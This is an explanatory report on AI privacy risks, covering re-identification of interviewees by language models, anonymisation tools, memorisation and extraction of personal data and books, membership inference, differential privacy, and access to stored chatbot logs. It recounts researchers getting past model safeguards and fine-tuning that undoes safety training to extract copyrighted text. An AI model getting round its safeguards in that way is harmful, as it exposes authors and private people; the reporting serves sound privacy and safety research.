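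Telling the AI systems to protect privacy and not identify anyone reduced accuracy the most, from an average of 75.1% to 21.6%. Two systems stopped naming people altogether, but Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, correctly named slightly more people than it had without the instruction.

In 37% of the cases where a system declined to give a name, the name had already appeared in its search results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no names, but its searches turned up the right one for 62% of the interviews. In 58% of the cases without a name, the answer still described the person, for example by job, employer and field of research, and a reader could paste that description into a search engine.

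A company can add the instruction to a chatbot it runs, but an attacker with an open-weight model can leave it out. Companies could instead watch for customers who try to identify people, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would work, because each stage of their method looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They suggest that websites limit bulk downloads of users' posts. This would slow down a search of a whole forum, but would do little to protect one person whose posts a stalker can read by hand.

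### What rewriting achieves and what it costs

A language model can also remove the clues that it is good at finding. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) built a system called AURA to do this. A model with web search first looks for details that could help identify the writer. AURA then masks the risky passages, drafts several replacements and keeps the version that reveals the least. If versions tie, it chooses the one that retains the most useful information. Marta's first sentence might become "My usual route was closed, so I walked to work and my blood sugar dropped." A diabetes researcher could still use most of that sentence, but it would no longer help someone studying tram closures.

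The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an earlier attack had traced to a person or a small group. They measured usefulness by how much information about the interviewees' backgrounds and opinions another model could still recover from the text. The table gives results against the strongest of three attacking models. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. The version tested enforces this limit by replacing words partly at random.

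| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names with Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting, an earlier method | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, best version for usefulness | 7 | 76.1% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differential privacy, loosest setting | 10 | 59.3% |

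The strictest form of differential privacy protected everyone but left nothing to study. AURA did better than the earlier rewriting method on both measures, but still lost about a quarter of the information. Asking a chatbot to anonymise a text in one go, as most people probably would, left between a third and two thirds of the interviews identifiable. The detailed instructions did worse than the short ones, perhaps because they also listed what to preserve.

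AURA offers no guarantee. It failed seven times against a model available in 2026, and a published interview stays available to later models. The researchers recommend that organisations test a text against several attacking models before releasing it, but this cannot cover future models.

People can use similar tools on their own posts. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two techniques. One rewrites the words that contribute most to a model's guess about the writer, and the other adds a short string of text that makes the model refuse to guess. Together they cut the accuracy of attribute inference from about 50% to below 5% on open models. The added string is more fragile than the rewriting because an attacker who notices it can delete it. Finding a working string also requires access to a model's internal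 probabilities, so the researchers could use only the rewriting for closed models.

Marta could run such a tool before she posts again. It would not change the copies others have already made of her old posts, and the other patients on the forum might find her new posts less helpful.

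## Personal data memorised by AI models

If a person's phone number was in a language model's training data, the model may be able to give it out without searching for it or deducing it. Suppose a web page in that data contains the words "For the Tuesday group, ring Marta Keller on", followed by her number. In training, the model predicts this text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, or *parameters*, to make the right token more likely.

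General knowledge helps a model predict most text. A model that has learned some geography, for example, can complete many different sentences about France. But nothing in the sentence about the Tuesday group determines the digits of Marta's number, so the model can predict them better only by associating them with those words. Training on the sentence once strengthens this association slightly, and training on other text may then weaken it, but training on the sentence fifty times strengthens it much more. A larger model also has more parameters in which to store such details without making its other predictions worse.

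Memorised text is *extractable* if somebody can get the model to produce it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the standard test in *Extracting books from production language models*. A researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and checks whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, too many to match by luck.

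Models usually pick among likely tokens partly at random, so one failed attempt to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that accounts for this. A passage is (*n*, *p*)-extractable if *n* independent attempts have at least a probability *p* of producing it at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. A phone number with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt therefore has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 230 attempts.

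*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) calls a string *k-eidetic* if it is extractable and appears in at most *k* training examples. A low *k* is more worrying, because a phrase found in thousands of documents is rarely private.

### Books recovered from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their safeguards. The researchers supplied none of the book after the opening and counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched it almost exactly. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the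 models' training data ended, and no model could continue it.

The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book. The cost covers the requests to continue.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

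These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but this may be because it had a better safeguard rather than because it had memorised less text. Most attempts to extract the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

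Further training can also undo safeguards. Several companies let customers *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, as a writing assistant might. They gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors and collected 100 answers for each passage. None of these books was in the fine-tuning data.

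Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average, and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with unbroken passages of more than 460 words.

The percentages are less dramatic than they sound because Liu and colleagues counted any matching run of five or more words and combined all 100 answers. When they fine-tuned models on one author's work and tested them on other authors' books, the models covered about 49% of a book on average. More than three quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. The models reproduced some books much more completely. For example, GPT-4o produced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

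Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors that was not in the fine-tuning examples. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. The models most likely memorised the text during their original training, and safety training only suppressed it. A comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B supports this explanation. The version without safety training reproduced a lot of text and the version with it almost none, but fine-tuning the safety-trained version restored most of what the other could produce.

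### A private person's address

Popular novels appear in training data many times, in pirated copies and quotations, whereas Marta's address may appear once or twice. The best direct evidence on whether models memorise personal details comes from the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails later became public, and the Pile, an open training set, includes a version of them.

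*On the Privacy of LLMs* tested seven models trained on the Pile, with between 70 million and 6 billion parameters. Because the training data is open, the researchers could count how often each email address and phone number occurred in it and check whether a number in a model's output was real. The table combines 315,000 outputs from all seven models.

| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
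|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14 to just under 50 | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| About 50 or more | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

The model had about a 1 in 600 chance of revealing an address that appeared once in its training data, against about 1 in 4 for one that appeared 50 times or more. Results on famous books are therefore a poor guide to the risk for a detail that appears on a single web page. They are more relevant to somebody whose phone number is in the signature of every email they send, if those emails become training data.

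Larger models also produced more real email addresses. Four of the models, from a family called Pythia, differ only in their number of parameters. With prompts that contained no real text, the smallest (70 million parameters) produced an average of one real address per 5,000 attempts. The next two produced 6 and 88, and the largest (1.4 billion parameters) produced 263. Commercial models are much larger than any model in this test, so they may memorise more, although their developers also add safeguards that these models lack.

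A model's design may also affect how much personal information it reveals. *Diffusion language models* fill in blanks over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Luo and colleagues found that these models reproduced much less personal information than ordinary models when both had to complete the same text.

Most of the email addresses models write are invented. In one set of 5,000 attempts, GPT-Neo-1.3B produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were real. An attacker who cannot see the training data would have trouble identifying the real ones.

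A model can also produce a correct email address without having memorised it. If it knows that Enron's addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, it can work out an employee's address from their name. Luo and colleagues cite the argument that hints of this kind in prompts have inflated estimates of memorisation, a problem that *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) tries to correct by controlling the hints. The objection is weaker for phone numbers, where only the area code follows a pattern. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia models were five times as likely to reproduce an area code as a full number, though even the area code can reveal roughly where someone lives.

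*Hubble* (2025) controlled the test another way, by planting biographies of invented people in the training data and repeating each one a set number of times. An 8-billion-parameter model could fill in the right email address for 86% of the biographies repeated most often.

Fine-tuning on a small private collection seems riskier than training on the web. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data of four models with about 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each detail appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the words that preceded each detail.

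Google's Gemma-2-2B completed 47% of the details that had appeared five times and 88% of those that had appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B completed almost none after ten appearances and 62% after 50. An organisation therefore can't assume that a number of repetitions that is safe for one model is safe for another. In a separate check that used the same 50 details at every level of repetition, Gemma-2-2B completed none of them after one appearance and 36% after five.

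A model can memorise text that appears only once in its training data. Al Sahili and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-1.3B on 1,000 passages that each appeared once in the Pile, the dataset it was trained on. Given the first half of a passage, their best method recovered the exact second half about 51% of the time. The passages came from a benchmark for extraction contests, so they may be easier to extract than average, and an attacker would already need the first half of the text.

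Someone could extract Marta's forum posts from a model, but this is unlikely, and a stranger would find them more easily with a search engine. The risk is greater if her clinic fine-tunes a model on years of letters that repeat her name, address and phone number at the top of every page.

### Membership inference

Some records can cause harm just by being in the training data. If the clinic fine-tunes its model only on letters to people with diabetes, anyone who can show that Marta's letter was among them learns her diagnosis, even if the model never reproduces a word of it. *Membership inference* is the attempt to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data.

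An attacker who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular record needs a copy of the record, or a good guess at it. The attacker measures how well the model predicts the record, then compares the score with those of similar models trained without it. The comparison is necessary because a model can predict a standard appointment letter well without having been trained on it.

The *likelihood ratio attack*, one of the strongest methods, does this by training many *reference models*, some with the record and some without. The attacker then calculates

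Λ = Pr(score | record used) / Pr(score | record not used).

If the clinic's model gives Marta's letter a score that is ten times as common among reference models trained on the letter as among those trained without it, Λ is 10. Someone who started with even odds that the letter was used in training should now put the odds at 10 to 1 that it was.

Researchers usually report the share of members that an attack finds (true positives) when it wrongly flags only 1% or 0.1% of non-members (false positives), because average accuracy can hide the danger. An attack that is slightly better than guessing for everybody can have the same average accuracy as one that is nearly certain about a few people and useless for the rest. The first would tell an attacker little about anyone, but the second would seriously harm those few people.

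False positives matter most when true matches are rare. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports finding 19.8% of members (records used in fine-tuning) at a false-positive rate of 1% on one dataset. If only one in 1,000 of the records an attacker checks is a member, about 2% of the flagged records will actually be members. On another dataset, the method found 2.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which leaves most people undetected but still exposes a few.

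These results are for fine-tuned models. Membership inference works less well on a large model's original training data, where the model may have been trained on each passage only once, among billions of others. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied the likelihood ratio attack to models with up to a billion parameters, training the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack beat guessing, but in practical settings it scored a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training reference models on the scale of a leading commercial model would cost far more than most attackers could pay.

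Some earlier studies reported better results because of a flaw in their tests. Al Sahili and colleagues describe research showing that the members and non-members in widely used tests differed in obvious ways, such as their dates. A simple program that counted words could tell them apart almost perfectly without using the language model.

Membership inference also applies to documents that a chatbot looks up while answering, even if they are not in its training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* tested such an attack on four collections of questions and answers. The attack ranked members above non-members between 58% and 90% of the time, depending on the collection.

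A company cannot use a weak membership result to show that nobody can extract its data, so it has to test for extraction directly. Noor and colleagues checked whether membership scores predicted which phone numbers and email addresses their models would reproduce. One of the newest scores ranked a reproduced detail above an unreproduced one only 54% of the time, and the best of the three they tried did so 69% of the time.

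### Removing duplicates, filtering answers and unlearning

Developers remove duplicates before training because repetition is the main cause of memorisation. Their programs usually look for repeated documents or long passages, so they can miss an email signature that repeats across otherwise different messages. Some duplicates had already been removed from the Pile's version of the Enron emails, yet 4,422 email addresses still occurred in it at least 50 times each. Developers can also mask every address they detect, though the audit of CommonPool showed how much detection tools miss.

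Output filters check an answer before the user sees it and block text that matches a protected source. They can work well for a known book. To filter personal data, an AI company would need a list of the details to block, and it may not know whose details are in its training data. Slightly altered copies can also get past a filter that looks for exact matches. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

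*Unlearning* aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as though certain records had never been in its training data. Retraining the model for every deletion request would cost too much, so cheaper methods train it a little further to make the unwanted text less likely. It is difficult to establish that the text is gone and not just harder to extract.

The book experiments give a reason to doubt unlearning. Liu and colleagues tested safety training, which is not designed to erase anything, so their results do not show that unlearning fails. But an unlearning method that only makes Marta's number less likely to appear could fail in the same way, and a later customer's fine-tuning could bring the number back. A convincing test of unlearning would therefore have to include further training. This matters to anyone who asks a company to erase their data, whether or not a model can itself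 legally be personal data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the model in the first place. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one record, such as Marta's letter. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

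Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Adding or removing Marta's letter can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

The definition limits what anyone can learn from membership inference. Suppose δ is 0 and an observer thinks the clinic is equally likely to have used Marta's letter or not. Any model the clinic releases is at most e^ε times as likely to result from training with the letter as without it. The observer's odds that the clinic used the letter can therefore rise from 1 to 1 to at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

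| ε | Highest possible odds | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 to 1 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the differential privacy guarantee alone still allows an attacker to become nearly certain that a person's data was in the training set, so a company that advertises differential privacy without stating its ε has promised very little.

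Known attacks are much less successful than these limits allow. Noor and colleagues found that membership inference was about as good as guessing at ε = 3, 5 and 8. At ε = 5, their models reproduced none of the planted details in 9,600 tests, even those that appeared 50 times. This is good evidence of practical protection, but only against the attacks they tried, whereas the mathematical limits also cover attacks not yet invented.

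The usual method of training a model with differential privacy calculates how each example would change the model's parameters and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the combined change from a large batch of examples, which hides the contribution of any single one.

Limiting the size of the changes made to a model during training, without adding noise, is not enough to prevent extraction of personal data. Noor and colleagues found that this limit cut extraction from Llama-3.2-1B from 64% to almost nothing for details that had appeared ten times, but the model still reproduced all the details that had appeared 50 times. For Gemma-3-1B, the limit raised extraction at 50 appearances from 62% to 83%.

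The guarantee of differential privacy also depends on what counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with a billion parameters, was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in a Google blog post, also called *VaultGemma*, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can learn one that occurs in many.

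If Marta wrote 200 posts, they would probably fall into many sequences, and the guarantee would cover each sequence separately. Repeated documents also weaken the guarantee, and some could enter VaultGemma's training data up to seven times. Leaving δ aside, the limit for seven copies is e^(7 × 2), or about 1.2 million to 1, which gives almost no protection. Counting everything one person wrote as a single record would solve this, but a developer who scrapes the web often cannot tell who wrote what.

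Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) object in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that differential privacy limits how much a record changes the chance of some output, but not the chance itself. A model could still produce a famous passage that it would have learned from other sources. This is a serious problem for copyright, but much less of one for a private phone number. If a model trained without Marta's number had a one in a million chance of producing it, then at ε = 2 a model trained on one copy would have a chance of at most about seven in a million, plus δ.

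### What differential privacy costs

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorisation. The earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, had all memorised some of theirs. Differential privacy also made VaultGemma less accurate. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

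| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |

Google describes the gap as roughly five years of progress. Not all of the gap comes from differential privacy, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training method. The drop in general knowledge is expected, because limiting the effect of each passage during training makes it harder to learn any fact that few passages mention, whether or not it is private.

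The model may also fill the gaps with false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had not been trained on those articles, scored 32.9%. The difference between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 could be due to chance, but human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. A clinic would have to weigh protecting its patients' letters against more mistakes in its model's advice.

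The loss of accuracy varies between models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Noor and colleagues found that fine-tuning at ε = 5 reduced Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 87% to 74%, and Llama-3.2-1B's from 79% to 47%. VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 32%, about the same as guessing among the test's three possible answers.

Developers can reduce the drawbacks of differential privacy by training a model normally on web data and applying the technique only when they fine-tune the model on sensitive records. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for differentially private training, reports that Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way. For the clinic, this would protect the letters while keeping most of what the model learned earlier, but it would not protect anything the model had already memorised from the web, including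 Marta's forum posts.

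## Who can read conversations with chatbots

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about the chats in its training data, but it does not protect the chats themselves, which the company stores as readable text. Anyone with access to the server can read them without an extraction attack, and more people have that access than most users probably realise.

### From the phone to the log

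Suppose Marta types "Do I have to tell my employer that I have diabetes?" into a chatbot app. Her phone encrypts the message, so the café whose wifi she is using cannot read it. The company's server normally decrypts it, because the model cannot answer without the actual words. The server adds earlier messages from the conversation, and often saved facts about her, then runs the model. It usually saves the question and answer in a log with the time and her account.

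Some apps are *wrappers*, which pass questions on to another company's model. The wrapper's maker can save Marta's question before forwarding it, and the model's provider may save it too. Deleting the chat in the app does not necessarily delete the provider's copy.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists other people who may see a user's data, including vendors such as cloud hosts and customer service firms. OpenAI may share data with government authorities when the law requires it or when the company decides that somebody has broken the law or OpenAI's rules, so police may receive a chat they never asked for. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get an alert about a serious safety concern. If Marta uses a ChatGPT account that belongs to her workplace, its administrators can read her chats, and her employer could learn from her question that she has diabetes.

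Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave email. Nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot, and more than a third had discussed their finances.

### How long companies keep chats

The periods below apply to personal accounts and come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

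| Chatbot | Ordinary chats | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons, or if OpenAI has already separated the chat from the account |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training; up to 2 years if safety software flags the chat |
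| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user deletes them sooner or changes the limit | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read the chat |

The exceptions mean that deleting a chat may leave a copy behind. Google keeps the chats its reviewers have read, along with related details such as the user's language and location, even after the user deletes the originals. In ChatGPT, a file can remain in the user's library after the chat that contained it is deleted, so Marta would have to delete a scanned clinic letter separately.

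OpenAI and Google both offer temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history. OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days, while Google keeps them for 72 hours.

### Employees and contractors

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, as Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026). Their ratings help make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human. Someone who works with the conversations told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

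The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations do not see usernames, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The summary sometimes shows how the person has used ChatGPT before and where they may live. Before contractors read the chats, OpenAI runs them through a program that removes personal details, but it acknowledges that the program can miss uncommon identifiers. Language models can also identify people from ordinary details, such as a job and a town, that no such program would remove.

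OpenAI discloses on a help page that authorised staff and outside contractors may read chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Users can opt out only of model improvement. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it told users about human readers, and pointed to a help page only after the article appeared.

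Other companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic told 404 Media that people review chats from users who have the relevant setting on, after it removes account identifiers. Google displays a notice in Gemini that people review some saved chats. Its reviewers may also read temporary chats for safety reasons.

In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over the practice. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI can point to its help page and the setting that lets users opt out of having their chats used for training. The dispute is a version of the older one about notice and choice, since the information was available but few users are likely to have read it.

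### Advertising trackers

Many websites contain *trackers*, pieces of code that notify a company such as Meta or Google when somebody visits a page. A tracker often sends the page's address or title as well, so a chat title such as "Telling my employer about diabetes" could reveal the subject even if the tracker doesn't send the conversation.

A ChatGPT user has sued OpenAI in California, claiming that it wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI asked the judge in August 2026 to dismiss the case, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The company argued that she had consented, because its terms and privacy policy warn that other companies may receive data about how people use ChatGPT, including what they type.

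That argument is hard to reconcile with the impression OpenAI gives users elsewhere. On its help page, OpenAI promises that it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers, while its privacy policy allows it to share "limited information" with marketing partners, some of it through cookies. All three statements could be true if only vendors such as cloud hosts receive prompts. The lawsuit may show what Meta and Google received.

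### The Chat & Ask AI leak

Strangers can also read chats when a company makes a mistake. Chat & Ask AI is an app that gives users access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its Turkish maker, Codeway, claims more than 50 million users. In January 2026, a security researcher known as Harry found that he could open the app's database, which held about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. He extracted a million messages from 60,000 users. The files contained complete chat histories with times and settings, and some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly.

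Codeway stored the chats in Firebase, a Google service that lets developers run an app without building their own servers. The developer writes rules that determine who may read each record. A safe rule checks that the person requesting a chat is the person who wrote it. If the rule checks only that the person has signed in, other users can read the chat too, and Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to sign in. Harry therefore did not need to steal a password or break any encryption.

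Digital Watch's *Security flaw reveals AI chat histories at scale* reports that Codeway said it fixed the flaw within hours of learning about it. But IDStrong's *What You Need to Know about the Chat & Ask AI Data Breach* points out that nobody can tell whether others had copied the data before then.

Firehound, a public list of leaky apps, gives a second set of figures for the leak, with 406 million records from more than 18 million users. The figures differ partly because Firehound's records included names and email addresses as well as chats. Volvoikar (2026), in *iOS Apps Have Been Leaking Users' Information. Here’s How to Stop It*, reports that 380 million of the records were messages.

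That still leaves more messages than in Harry's figures, but fewer users. The leak also exposed some data from people who used Codeway's other apps, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), so the higher user count may include them. The counts may also date from different days. Neither explanation is confirmed. Harry also created Firehound, so the two sets of figures do not corroborate each other. It seems safe to conclude that the database exposed at least 300 million messages and 18 million people.

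Of the 198 iPhone apps on Firehound's list in January, 196 exposed user data. Firehound is a list of apps that leak, so nearly all of them would be expected to, but Intelligibberish's *99% of AI Chat Apps Are Leaking Your Data* (2026) treats the result as a failure rate for AI apps in general. heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* notes that the criteria for choosing apps are unclear and that some of the apps are for fitness or education. Intelligibberish also describes a separate scan in which Harry found the Firebase flaw in 103 of 200 AI apps. That scan is a better guide to how common the problem is, though those 200 may not be typical of AI apps either.

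### Shared chats in search engines

In 2025, strangers could find some ChatGPT conversations with a Google search. ChatGPT lets users share a chat by creating a link to a web page, which anyone with the address can read. For a short time, OpenAI also offered a checkbox that let search engines list the page.

A researcher collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that had been searchable on Google, some of them sensitive. In 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature that made chats searchable a "short-lived experiment" and said the company had removed it. He stressed that users had to choose a chat to share and then tick a box to make it searchable. This makes the episode different from a leak, though some users may not have understood that ticking the box would let anyone find the page.

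According to the AI Incident Database, some chats that had disappeared from Google were still readable to anyone who knew the link on the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found shared conversations from several chatbots there. Someone who wants a friend to see an answer can avoid creating a public link by copying the text into a message.

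### The court order for ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their articles without permission. Their lawyers want users' chats in order to see how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles and how people use it for news.

On 13 May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have erased, including those that users had deleted, which it usually erases within 30 days. The order covered all personal accounts, free and paid, and many business customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI to keep their data. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September. In October, OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) said that the company was still holding some chats from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could access.

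The publishers also wanted to read some of the chats. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out the main steps as follows.

- **July 2025:** The publishers asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI changed its offer. It would search the 20 million and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work.
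- **7 November 2025:** Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and later refused to reconsider.
- **5 January 2026:** District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders.

Wang reasoned that even chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could matter, because OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was "fair use", a defence that depends partly on how people use ChatGPT. She accepted that users had a genuine interest in privacy but thought three safeguards protected it: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the publishers' lawyers and experts could do with the chats.

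OpenAI objected that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant. "No court would require Google to hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages", it told the court, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025). It also cited an earlier case in which an appeals court protected wiretapped phone calls. Stein answered that those calls were recorded secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily and nobody disputed the company's right to keep them. He added that no rule required Wang to choose the least intrusive method.

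Stein's point about voluntary disclosure is weak. Marta gave OpenAI her question to get an answer, and under Nissenbaum's theory that does not make it appropriate for a newspaper's lawyers to read it. OpenAI's comparison with Gmail is also weak, because the company itself had proposed the sample of 20 million. Ryan Kriger, a former lawyer in the Federal Trade Commission's privacy division, told Bloomberg Law that a company that cared about privacy would not have collected so much data.

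The protective order is probably a better safeguard than removing names. De-identified text can often be traced to its writer, but Kriger could not imagine lawyers bound by a court order trying to do so. The sample's small size is less reassuring for frequent users. If OpenAI held 20 billion logs and chose at random, any one conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected, but someone with 500 conversations had about a 39% chance of having at least one selected.

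On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains. Her order was short, and she promised fuller reasons later. Together, the two orders cover up to 108 million logs, close to the 120 million the publishers first requested.

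### Chats as evidence

The lawyers in the copyright case are not interested in any particular user, but in other cases one person's chats are the evidence. The Washington Post found at least 12 American cases over two years, both criminal and civil, in which private chats with AI became part of the court record, as Racovsky (2026) reports in *ChatGPT como testigo*. The true number is probably higher, because no public register lists such cases.

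In 2023 a teenager sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that they had contributed to an addiction to social media and harmed his mental health. In October 2024 he told ChatGPT that his father had said he would receive a million dollars in compensation, and asked what this meant. The exchange became part of the court file. In July 2026 his lawyers settled with three of the companies and dropped the claim against Meta, partly because they doubted that he could cope with a long trial. The companies deny the allegations.

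US law gives special protection, called *privilege*, to confidential conversations with a lawyer and, in many cases, a therapist. Conversations with a chatbot have no comparable protection of their own, even on the same subject. *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that a lawsuit could force the company to produce a user's most sensitive chats, and called this "very screwed up".

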